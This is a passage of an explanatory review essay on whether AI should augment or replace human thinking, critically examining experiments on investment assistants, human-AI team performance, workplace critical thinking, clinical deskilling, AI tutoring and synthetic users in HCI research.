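In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested the idea on 32 professional pilots, using four versions of a program for choosing an emergency airport. One version recommended up to three airports once something had gone wrong. Another showed a table of nearby airports throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, but made no recommendations. A third combined the two, and a fourth showed the table without any AI.

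In one scenario the program rated Hanover best because it didn't account for heavy traffic there. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendations than with the plain table. Pilots who had seen the running hints were more likely to think of the traffic and go elsewhere. But they still chose Hanover more often than pilots who had only the plain table and no AI, who did best on this measure.

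The recommendations didn't save time by themselves either, because pilots used the time they gained for checking. In another scenario, they did speed up decisions when pilots also had the hints. Those pilots had already prepared a plan, and the recommendation confirmed it. These are early results, with an average of eight pilots per version, but they suggest that a recommendation does less harm when it arrives after the user has done some thinking.

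### Two assistants built on one model

For their own experiment, Reicherts, Zhang and the others chose investing in exchange-traded funds because they wanted a complex decision with no single right answer. These funds hold a collection of assets and trade on a stock exchange like shares. The researchers built a simulated trading website with 31 funds covering the main regions, industries and popular themes. Both assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and received the same information: the user's current holdings, details of every fund, and a description of the investor.

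When the user presses a button, the RecommendAI assistant proposes two to four funds, with a short reason for each and a rough split of the money. In one case it advised putting the largest amount into a fund of big American companies, a good part into a European fund, and less into clean energy and into shares whose prices move little.

Users of ExtendAI explain in a text box which funds they plan to buy or sell and why, and the assistant returns the text with its comments added in bold. One participant planned to put $2,000 into a technology fund because of the AI boom. ExtendAI added that a few large companies dominated the fund, which could make its price more volatile, and suggested balancing it with other sectors or regions.

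A written plan is a cognitive trace in Scaife and Rogers's sense because it records a person's reasoning where they can inspect it. ExtendAI gives feedback on that trace. The team told it to avoid recommending particular funds so that the two assistants would differ sharply. They also allowed only one request to each assistant.

### The simulated years

The 21 participants joined by video call. Each played a rather cautious 40-year-old with a stable job who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. They first invested $10,000 in August 2024 without any AI, to get used to the website. They then moved on to August 2026 and August 2028, receiving another $10,000 and using a different assistant each time. The order of the assistants was random, and 11 people used RecommendAI first.

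The team invented the prices and economic news for the later years so that nobody could profit from remembering how markets had actually moved. In each round, participants rated how well informed and how confident they felt about their decision. They then saw how their portfolio had done over the following two years and rated their satisfaction. At the end, the team interviewed participants for about 23 minutes each.

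| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Effort score (higher means harder) | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Felt well informed | 71% | 71% |
| Confident before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Got new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Found it helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Would use something like it | 76% | 86% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

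People took about as long with ExtendAI as in the first round without AI, which averaged 18 minutes. Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes, almost the whole difference in time between the two assistants. People also opened the details of more funds with ExtendAI, about 20 of the 31, compared with 13 with RecommendAI. So RecommendAI saved time partly because its users looked at fewer alternatives.

The difference in effort is small, given that one task took twice as long as the other. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people using ExtendAI make most of their effort before the AI responds, while people using RecommendAI make it afterwards, when they evaluate the proposals. One participant found RecommendAI more work because he wanted to check every point it made. ExtendAI's comments needed only a "small check" because they built on what he had already thought.

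With RecommendAI, 18 people felt confident, but only nine were satisfied later. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people may have relied too much on the assistant, or felt less ownership of the decision and blamed the assistant when it went badly. With ExtendAI, 14 people were confident and 14 were satisfied, which the researchers took as a sign that people understood the risks adequately.

But the 14 confident people and the 14 satisfied people need not be the same. As few as seven could have been both, in which case the other seven satisfied people doubted their decision. To show that ExtendAI made confidence more accurate, the team would have to compare each person's two ratings. The result for RecommendAI is firmer, because at least nine of the 18 confident people were not satisfied, however the ratings pair up.

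Satisfaction is also a doubtful test of an investment decision, because a sensible ten-year portfolio can lose money in its first two years and a reckless one can make money. The researchers scripted the prices, so a participant's disappointment may reflect the script for those two years more than how well the participant had chosen.

### How much better were the outcomes?

Reicherts and colleagues claim in their abstract that ExtendAI led to "slightly better outcomes", but they drop the word "slightly" in their conclusion. Their evidence is how much the diversification of each portfolio changed after the participant used each assistant. The standard deviations in brackets show how much the changes varied from person to person.

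| Average change in the portfolio | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | +3.00 (5.93) | +2.33 (4.25) |
| Unevenness across countries | −0.73 (1.21) | −0.37 (1.14) |
| Unevenness across sectors | −0.28 (1.74) | −0.35 (1.50) |

A bigger fall in unevenness is better, so ExtendAI was ahead on both measures for countries and RecommendAI was ahead on sectors. The team ran no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory. The spreads are wide enough to make the order uncertain. ExtendAI led by 0.67 in the number of countries, with a margin of error of about three either way if we treat the two sets of results as separate samples. It led by 0.36 on evenness across countries, with a margin of about 0.7. Pairing each person's two results might narrow these margins, but the paper gives only averages and spreads. ExtendAI may well have helped more, but these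 figures aren't enough to show it.

The measure of unevenness also has a problem, because it compares each portfolio with an equal split. A fund that tracks the world's stock markets holds far more in the United States than in Denmark, since American companies are worth more. Such a fund would look unbalanced, though few advisers would object to it.

Diversification can also improve while the advice gets less personal. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined investment advice from leading language models and found that letting them search the web made the recommended portfolios more diversified but also more alike from one client to the next. With or without search, the advice depended mostly on how much risk clients said they could tolerate, and hardly on their age, income or how long they planned to invest. Reicherts and colleagues could not have seen this weakness, because all their participants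 played the same investor. A user checking one recommendation would not notice it either, because finding it requires comparing the advice given to many people.

Their measures of influence are even harder to compare. They report that 45% of the trades people made after using RecommendAI were ones it had suggested. For ExtendAI, they report that 23% of trades had not been in the participant's written plan. Suppose Tom wants a European fund before he consults either assistant. If RecommendAI happens to suggest that fund and he buys it, the trade counts as the AI's influence, but if he writes the fund into his plan for ExtendAI and then buys it, the trade doesn't count. ExtendAI's figure also misses any trade that Tom planned and then dropped because of the feedback. Reicherts and colleagues describe both figures as rough indicators, and it would be wrong to conclude from them that RecommendAI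 had twice as much influence.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment, has a better design for measuring how much advice changes people's choices. Participants first choose a portfolio from eleven products without help. They then see a GPT model's recommendation, with or without written reasons, and can revise their choice. Comparing the two portfolios would show how much Tom had changed his choice, whichever kind of advice he received.

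### Who took part, and what they preferred

The team first recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The advertisement asked for investing experience, but four out of five people recruited there could not answer basic questions about their investing. The researchers then turned to mailing lists and people they knew, and found 20 of the final 21 participants this way. Sixteen of the 21 had a graduate degree.

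This was a reasonable way to find people who understood the task, but it limits what the study can show. Participants who know the researchers may guess which assistant is the new one and judge it more favourably. People who write for a living, as many graduates do, may also find it easier to put an investment strategy into words. Even in this group, some complained that typing out their plan was annoying or that explaining their reasons was hard.

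Reicherts and colleagues conclude from the 10 to 11 split that there are two kinds of user, those who welcome ready-made recommendations and those who want to stay involved. Their list of participants suggests that the order in which people used the assistants may also explain the split. Of the 21 participants, 15 preferred the assistant they used first, including seven of the 10 who started with ExtendAI and eight of the 11 who started with RecommendAI.

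A split that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the order may not have mattered. But some people who seemed to prefer thinking, or being told, may have got used to one way of working and resented the change. Asking the same people again after a month with both assistants would help to distinguish a lasting preference from habit.

The researchers also asked participants who had really made the decision, on a slider from −50 (entirely the AI) to +50 (entirely the participant). This question is close to the central one about augmentation, but the paper doesn't report the answers. The authors say they report only ratings that differed meaningfully between the assistants, so perhaps these differed little. If so, that would weaken their suggestion that people felt less ownership of decisions made with RecommendAI, which they support with interviews and satisfaction ratings.

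### Three tensions

Reicherts and colleagues used the interviews to identify three tensions in designing such assistants. One is between advice people can act on and advice that keeps them thinking. A participant admitted following RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it". Another said that ExtendAI had commented on his funds without telling him what to do instead. The pattern had exceptions, including a man who thought he had reflected more with RecommendAI.

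The next tension is between new ideas and ideas that fit the user's own thinking. RecommendAI brought up funds that people had not considered, while one participant found ExtendAI too "stuck in my way of doing things". But the ratings differed by only three people, 14 against 11, and it is unsurprising that RecommendAI seemed fresher, because its instructions required it to suggest at least two funds the user didn't own.

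People also tended to ignore advice that didn't fit their approach. Some used the invented news to guess which funds would rise soon, and dismissed ExtendAI's remarks about diversification as too general. Those remarks were probably more useful than the news for a cautious investor with ten years to wait. One man realised that he had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy, and a woman warned that such confirmation would make her overconfident. Some participants found ExtendAI too positive. Reicherts and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o and think designers could counter it by instructing the model to be more critical.

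The remaining tension is over timing. An assistant's proposal can anchor people's later thinking if it comes too early, but if the assistant waits too long, they will have made up their minds. ExtendAI helped most when people's ideas were still forming. For example, a woman who was unsure about investing in three emerging sectors saw the problem more clearly after the feedback. A man with a finished plan said that people at that stage treat new information as noise, because "you just want to believe in your belief".

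The prototypes' design caused some of this. People could ask ExtendAI only once, so they had good reason to finish their plan before asking. If they could have asked after each sentence, they would have had less of a plan to defend.

Reicherts and colleagues expect that designers could reconcile new ideas with the user's own reasoning, and one of their interviews supports this. A participant had planned to choose one of two health-related funds, but ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses, so he could diversify by holding both. This idea was new to him but followed from his own plan.

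They are more doubtful about resolving the conflict between specific advice and engagement. The pilots give some reason for optimism, since those who had kept track of the surrounding airports could use a specific recommendation without restarting their reasoning from it. An investment assistant could similarly comment on the user's plan first and name two or three suitable funds only when asked.

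One participant also suggested letting people set up mock trades on the screen and add a line of reasoning to each, instead of writing an essay about their strategy. They would still explain their choices but would no longer have to list them in prose.

### Process-oriented support

Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, use these studies to argue for process-oriented support, in which a designer finds out what people struggle with in a task and designs the AI to help with it. Tankelevitch and colleagues borrowed the term from them. For pilots, the main difficulty is gathering information from several sources. For stock investors, it is keeping to a strategy when the market moves, which the earlier probing chatbot was meant to help with.

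Such support doesn't have to make people work harder. Zhang and Reicherts mention a system by Lindvall and colleagues for pathologists, who have to find small structures in enormous images. The software takes them to regions that might contain a tumour without revealing the model's assessment of each one. Lindvall's team set it to flag too many regions rather than miss any, so if the pathologist finds no tumour in the flagged regions, the rest of the image is probably also clear. The machine does most of the searching and the pathologist makes the judgement, a division of labour that Rogers had accepted for scientists' data in 2006.

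Zhang and Reicherts describe four choices that designers face: when the AI should step in, whether it should provide, select or interpret information, how much users must write down, and how much the AI should slow them down. They don't claim that one setting suits every task. They think an assistant that interprets information needs particular care because it can easily reduce the user's autonomy.

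Their case against ready-made answers also draws on experiments with simpler tasks. People over-relied on a recommending system more as they used it repeatedly, even in short sessions spread over a longer period, and more when decisions were difficult. Zhang ran one of these studies online with 200 participants. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the decision was easy but helped less as it became harder. People who had no idea of the answer also couldn't judge the reasons given for it.

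More recent evidence is more favourable to recommendations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only a model's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%, better than the 60% the model scored alone. They often reasoned well backward from a proposed answer, but they corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes. Also, unlike an investment decision, a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer.

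Zhang and Reicherts claim more for their approach than the two main experiments support. They report that the running hints given to pilots caused less over-reliance than recommendations, but leave out that the plain table caused even less. ExtendAI's users diversified slightly better with fewer trades, and Zhang and Reicherts take this as a sign that those users understood their portfolios better. People made 5.2 trades on average with ExtendAI and 6.0 with RecommendAI, but the numbers varied so much between people that this difference could easily be due to chance.

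It is also uncertain whether ExtendAI caused anyone to reason forward. The researchers did not ask participants to think aloud, because the task was already demanding, so their account of people's reasoning relies on interviews afterwards. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) argues more broadly that research of this kind still lacks a model of how designs that go beyond recommending influence their users, and it sets out to build one.

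ExtendAI and RecommendAI are also hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. ExtendAI's users write a plan, get the AI's response later, and receive comments instead of named funds. If they did choose better, writing the plan might be enough to explain it. Zhang and Reicherts acknowledge that some participants benefited just from putting their reasons into words, as programmers sometimes find a mistake by explaining their code to a rubber duck.

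*LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) separates these effects better. Everyone writes a mathematics problem, and a language model assesses it by the same criteria. Some people then receive two guiding questions, and others two rewritten versions of their problem. Because everyone has written a draft and gets help at the same point, the comparison isolates the difference between prompting a revision and supplying one.

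Researchers could adapt this to investing by having everyone write a plan. One group would get comments on it, another would get a revised plan with named funds, and a third would get nothing. If the third group did as well as the first, a blank text box would be enough without the AI.

They could also add a final round without help. In the original study, participants who reached August 2030 only looked up what their portfolio was worth. If participants had invested once more, without an assistant, the researchers could have begun to see whether challenging participants' reasoning had made them better at choosing funds on their own.

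## Whether augmentation works and whether it gets built

Reicherts and colleagues compared two assistants for investors but did not have GPT-4o invest the money by itself. It might have done better than most of the participants. That would be awkward for anyone who argues for augmentation, because an employer who cares only about results could ask what the person adds.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

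*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applies two standards. "Human augmentation" means that people perform better with AI than without it, and "human-AI synergy" means that people and AI together perform better than the better of the two alone. This sense of augmentation is narrower than Rogers's because it covers only measured performance, but it is the part of her claim that experiments can test most easily.

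A meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on non-generative AI. It put accuracy, errors and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of those without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

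The combinations fell 0.27 short of the better partner when people chose between fixed options, but came out 0.19 ahead when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that AI can fill in the routine parts of a document or picture while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually made the final choice.

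Someone can improve with AI and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose Maya checks insurance claims for fraud. Out of 100 claims, she judges 70 correctly on her own, and a program judges 90 correctly. When she sees the program's verdict before giving hers, she judges 84 correctly. The program helps her get 14 more claims right, but her employer would get another six right by using the program alone.

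Maya caught three of the program's ten mistakes but overruled nine of its correct verdicts, so she scored 90 + 3 − 9 = 84. To beat the program, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces. If she caught half of its mistakes, which would be very good, she could overrule four correct verdicts and still beat it. If an upgrade brought the program to 98 out of 100, catching half of its mistakes would mean catching one, and a single wrong objection would cancel the gain.

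Real experiments show the same pattern. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the researchers who ran that experiment used the same design for classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Across all the experiments they collected, the combinations gained 0.46 over the better partner when that was the person, and lost 0.54 when it was the AI.

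However, expertise does not guarantee that augmentation works. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which using an AI did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, although the AI was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them. The radiologists often overrode the AI when it was confident, and often followed it when it was uncertain, even where their own assessment was better.

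### Generative AI and the same shortfall

In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier collection. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
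|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The intervals overlap, so the shortfall has not clearly grown, but generative AI has not removed it either. The evidence for the two rows is unequal, because only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the AI alone. Smaller experiments also tended to report bigger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Individual results vary greatly around both averages. In the law-school test described earlier, for example, people who read a model's explanations beat the model.

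People and AI did better together in experiments that divided the work between them, such as by giving each a different sub-task, but only three experiments in the 2024 collection had tried this. The newer analysis, unlike the older one, also links explanations from the AI to bigger gains over working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compared many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat the results as ideas to test. If the result about dividing work holds up, it partly supports Rogers, who was happy for software to manage a scientist's data. But it also means that the most promising way to outperform the AI alone involves handing some of the work over to it completely.

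Neither analysis is a good test of the AI that Rogers wants. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, usually a suggested answer. The 2026 analysis excludes any study in which a person plays the part of the machine, so Rogers's experiment with the obesity graphs would not qualify.

The nearest evidence comes from "cognitive forcing", which makes users think before they can adopt a system's answer, for example by making them wait for it. Bucinca (2025), in *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, argues that designers wrongly assume people always think about the advice they get, and reports that forcing them to do so significantly reduced over-reliance. This is encouraging for Rogers but doesn't settle whether augmentation works, because if Maya thinks harder, she may catch more of the program's mistakes but may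 also find more reasons to overrule it when it is right.

### Is there still a case for the person?

If accuracy is all that counts and the AI is more accurate, these results favour automation. They also suggest that the problem will grow as AI improves, because people will gain more from using it but find it harder to add anything to what it does alone. A company could truthfully report that its software makes Maya much better at her job and still decide that it doesn't need her.

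One reply is that some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose nine of the program's ten mistakes cost £500 each and the tenth is a missed fraud of £100,000, for a total of £104,500. If Maya catches the big fraud, her 16 remaining mistakes cost £8,000. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can do great harm. But this justifies keeping Maya only if she catches the expensive cases, which her employer would have to measure. Bainbridge's evidence about monitoring for rare events gives reason to doubt that she will.

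Rogers has a better reply where the right answer depends on the person. Nobody can judge an AI's answer to whether Priya should become a ward manager without asking what she wants from her working life. An AI working alone is not an alternative here, because the decision is Priya's to make. This reply applies to many personal choices and some professional ones, such as which research question to pursue, but not to checking insurance claims.

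Maya may also have to do the job without the program one day, or judge whether a new version is any good. Whether she can do either depends on how working with the program has affected her skill.

### Critical thinking at work

Vaccaro and colleagues say their averages do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) approached this question by surveying 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They collected 936 examples of tasks. For each one, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made six kinds of thinking more or less effortful.

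They reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples and usually found it easier with AI. Understanding and organising ideas took less effort in 79% of the examples where it applied, and evaluating ideas took less in 55%. Evaluation was also the activity that most often took more effort with AI, at about 16%.

People who trusted the AI with a particular task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds, so a 60% chance of thinking critically would drop to about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking.

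These are correlations between self-reports, so they cannot show that AI makes anyone think less. An easy task could produce the same pattern, because it gives people good reason both to trust the AI and to skip checking. One participant who wanted a passage to sound more professional said critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". Lee and colleagues also accept that less effort could mean people are thinking as much as before with better support, handing the thinking over, or confusing an easier task with easier thinking.

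The reasons people gave are probably more useful to Rogers than the correlations. Forty-four participants said they lacked the time to think critically. One was a sales representative who used AI to save time because she had to meet a daily quota or risk losing her job. She probably wouldn't accept an assistant that asked probing questions unless her manager lowered the quota. Only 13 participants mentioned developing their skills as a reason to think harder. But according to Microsoft Research, participants said they put more effort into critical thinking with AI than without it when a high-stakes task required accuracy.

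### Doctors without their assistant

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of what doctors did instead of asking them about it. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Looking only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, the researchers counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

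Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. If the patients were similar, doctors missed adenomas in about six more of every hundred examinations.

This is closer to evidence of lost skill than the survey is, because it measures unaided work. But the clinics may have changed in other ways between the two periods. They may have become busier, for example, leaving doctors less time for each patient. Comparing them with clinics that had not introduced AI would help rule this out. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may still have been able to spot the growths but have searched less carefully after getting used to a machine that pointed them out. Either would be equally bad for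 the patient, but the difference matters to a designer because attention is probably easier to restore than skill.

### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish school

The strongest evidence about cause comes from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some pupils a plain chatbot for maths practice and others a guided tutor, both running on GPT-4.

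*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. About fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, and pupils practised with whatever help their class had been assigned, then sat an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The table shows the average marks, converted to a scale of 100. The marks for the groups that used AI are adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

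| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the book group in practice but 17% worse in the exam, so the practice marks alone would have made the chatbot look successful. Pupils who had used the chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. Satisfaction ratings in studies like the ExtendAI experiment are therefore a poor guide to learning.

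The researchers built the tutor by giving GPT-4 the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make, both supplied by teachers, and telling it to offer hints without giving the answer away. The plain chatbot had none of this, and when the researchers asked it for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. They think pupils did poorly in the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch", rather than because of its errors. When the chatbot was prone to faulty reasoning on a practice problem, its users did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. If copying is the main cause, a more accurate chatbot could do more harm, because pupils would have even less reason to work anything out.

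Because the school had assigned pupils to classes at random and the researchers assigned the classes to the three kinds of help, the difference in exam marks is very likely due to the help. That supports Rogers on an important point, since the same model had different effects depending on how people had designed the assistant. But the tutor, which withheld answers much as she recommends, only avoided the harm. After four sessions with it, pupils did no better on their own than pupils who had practised with a textbook. The exams also came straight after practice, so they didn't measure what pupils remembered a month later.

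Others have reached similar conclusions about unguided use. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom studies, warns that general chatbots without such guidance can harm critical thinking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts current AI with a good mentor, who puts a learner's growth ahead of immediate results.

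Even a well-designed tutor helps only those who choose to use it. FutureEd reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that many college students appeared to use AI to get answers. In the Turkish experiment, pupils with the tutor had no plain chatbot to switch to and staff stopped them from opening other websites, but at home they could open a plain chatbot in seconds.

### What the patents show

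Augmentation also has to be built to make a difference, and Constantinides and Quercia argue that developers mostly aim to automate. They draw on two of their earlier studies, covering 24,758 AI patents filed over about a decade, and conclude that the vast majority of the patents suit tasks where AI would replace people instead of working with them. In healthcare, they found more patents for things like automated analysis of heart scans than for systems that help a doctor plan a patient's treatment.

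In an earlier study, *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) scored 3,237 American AI patents by how far each broke with existing technology. They labelled the top quarter "disruptive" and the bottom quarter, which improve on existing tools, "consolidating". They then matched patents to job tasks by comparing the wording of patent abstracts and task descriptions. Consolidating patents tended to match predictable tasks that people do alone. Disruptive patents matched mental and less predictable tasks, also mostly done alone. Hardly any patents of either kind matched work that people do together.

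This is weaker evidence of automation than it sounds, because an invention whose patent shares vocabulary with a task probably concerns that task but may help the worker instead of replacing them. A program that measures narrowed arteries could write the report by itself or show the doctor where to look. Solitary work doesn't imply automation either, since ExtendAI also helps one person at a time. Constantinides and Quercia give no percentage for automation or augmentation, so readers can't tell how big the imbalance is. A patent's owner may also never build the invention, or may sell it for a different use.

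Constantinides and Quercia offer several explanations for the imbalance. Companies can save on wages within a year, while the benefits of a more capable workforce take longer to appear. Augmentation is also harder to design, because it has to fit how people work and what they value in their jobs. Patents have drawn on only 13.4% of publications from the main HCI venues, compared with 25% in computer vision. By this last explanation, Rogers's own field is partly responsible. They want HCI researchers to work inside companies and to release prototypes for particular jobs that others can build on.

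### A review that AI carried out

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis is also an example of how much work people now delegate to AI. The researchers chose the question, wrote the rules and assembled a first set of papers. AI agents running on OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, did most of the rest. The agents found and screened 15,495 records, picked 2,403 papers to read in full, kept 420 and extracted the 1,955 results. They repeat the process on a schedule as new papers appear.

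After completing the system, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which at the reading stage was about 1% of what the agents read. A second AI from another company also checked samples. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no wrong figures in the results from 30 papers. The researchers warn that different models may make the same errors. They did not compare the agents with a team of people doing the same review, or with people and agents working together, which is the comparison they ask other researchers to make.

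The project shows how far delegation can go in skilled work, though one project can't show how much work people delegate in general. The researchers kept control of the aims and the rules, which fits Shneiderman's ideal of high automation with high human control. But a junior researcher who would once have learned to judge experiments by reading hundreds of them gets much less practice.

### The case for automation

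The same project also supports the case for automation. Screening 15,495 abstracts at one a minute would take a person 258 hours, or more than six working weeks, before anyone had read a full paper. Every update would add more, which is why researchers rarely update such reviews by hand. The agents therefore made possible a regularly updated review that would otherwise probably not exist, rather than only taking over work that somebody was already doing.

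The savings are easier to see when someone is already doing the work, but they are also harder on that person. If Maya spends ten minutes on each claim and costs her employer £20 an hour, 100 claims cost about £333 in wages. Using the program alone avoids that cost and gets more of the claims right. The savings could make insurance cheaper for many people, or they could go entirely to shareholders. Constantinides and Quercia cite the economist David Autor's finding that automation has mainly hit routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale, leaving workers with fewer ways to move up. Improving the design of Maya's screen would not change how the gains are shared.

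Some work is also dangerous or dull enough that people are better off without it. Constantinides and Quercia concede that machines can protect workers from heavy machinery and toxic chemicals, though they want people to keep some oversight even there. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which 65% of physicians saw AI as useful for reducing administrative work. Rogers could readily accept this kind of automation, since a doctor who no longer has to type up notes may have more time to think about the patient.

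The argument from access is perhaps the hardest for Rogers to answer. Studies of augmentation usually test whether experts do better with AI, but many people have no expert to turn to. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared maths hints written by ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors and with no hints. Among 274 participants, only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' was not significant, though this doesn't show that they were equally effective. But tutors take a long time to write hints, and a pupil whose school can't afford tutors may get no help without AI.

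People without an expert to consult also struggle to check an AI's work. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' survey said they couldn't tell whether a translation or a piece of maths was right. Letting such people overrule the AI may make the result worse, as it did when people judged hotel reviews. A tenant who gets an eviction notice in a language she barely reads needs an accurate translation that evening, and questions about what she thinks it says would only delay her. She would be safer still with a human translator, if she could find and afford one.

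## Generative AI in place of users and researchers

HCI researchers asked for AI that would augment people instead of replacing them, but generative AI can now do part of the researchers' own job. In *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, Rogers, Elizabeth Churchill, Matt Jones, Lucia Terrenghi and Johannes Schöning consider how the field should respond. They wrote it for a 90-minute panel in Barcelona, which CHI 2026's *Accepted Panels* (2026) lists for 16 April. They wrote it before the event, so it shows what they wanted to debate and may not match what the audience concluded.

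Rogers and colleagues say that generative AI can competently do many tasks that people in human-computer interaction (HCI) used to do, such as simulating users, analysing interviews, designing websites and even writing "an impressive CHI paper". They think these developments are in many ways inevitable, but they leave open whether HCI should embrace or resist them, and what the field will become if it keeps moving this way.

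They give too little support for the word "competently". They cite Schmidt and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that designers will need far less direct involvement from people because language models have absorbed so many accounts of human experience. They also cite an article, co-written by Churchill, on how much faster research could go. But the organisers of another panel at the same conference complained that AI had brought CHI more low-quality papers and reviews. Both may be right, since a model can help careful researchers write good papers while also letting careless ones produce more bad papers.

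Whose work the AI takes over also matters. A model may augment the researcher by suggesting interview questions, but if it also answers them, it replaces the people the research was supposed to serve. They gain nothing from the time this saves the researcher unless the product is as good as it would have been with their help.

### How synthetic users are made, and how well they match

A synthetic user is a simulated person that generative AI creates to answer a researcher's questions in place of a real user. Rogers and colleagues mention a company called Synthetic Users that offers "human-like AI participants" and says its artificial interviews are accurate enough to inform design.

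Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, checked such claims against 12 first-click studies that organisations had already run with real people. In a first-click study, participants see a picture of a screen, get a task such as activating a membership, and click where they would start. The 12 studies had 45 tasks and 3,431 participants in total.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same welcome message, instructions, tasks and pictures as the real participants. The model could not point to places on a picture accurately, so they also gave it a list of the things it could click, such as a sign-in link in the upper right. They described the people it should imitate by age, gender, education, personality and experience with the topic, mostly using what the real participants had said about themselves. In the main version, they described the whole group at once, and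 the model returned a number of clicks for each item without simulating individuals doing the task. In another version, the model played one person at a time.

The spread of the model's clicks differed significantly from that of people's clicks in 53% of the tasks. The model's most popular item was also people's favourite in 71% of the tasks. The figures below are averages, except for the last row, which shows how much the share of people giving the top rating varied between questions.

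| | GPT-4.1 | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Different items clicked per task | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Variety of clicks (0 = all the same, 1 = evenly spread) | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Variation in the share giving the top rating | 9 points | 23 points |

In most tasks, GPT gave nearly all its clicks to one option. It often missed the second or third most popular choice, and sometimes the first. People misread labels, clicked on banners that did nothing, or gave up and went to the contact page. Designers run first-click tests largely to find such mistakes.

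A 71% match is hard for a team to rely on. If the errors are independent, the model has about a 36% chance (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71) of identifying the right favourite in all three of a team's tasks, and the team can't tell which answers to doubt. A fair comparison would be how often a small group of real people, say 20, picks the same favourite as a few hundred.

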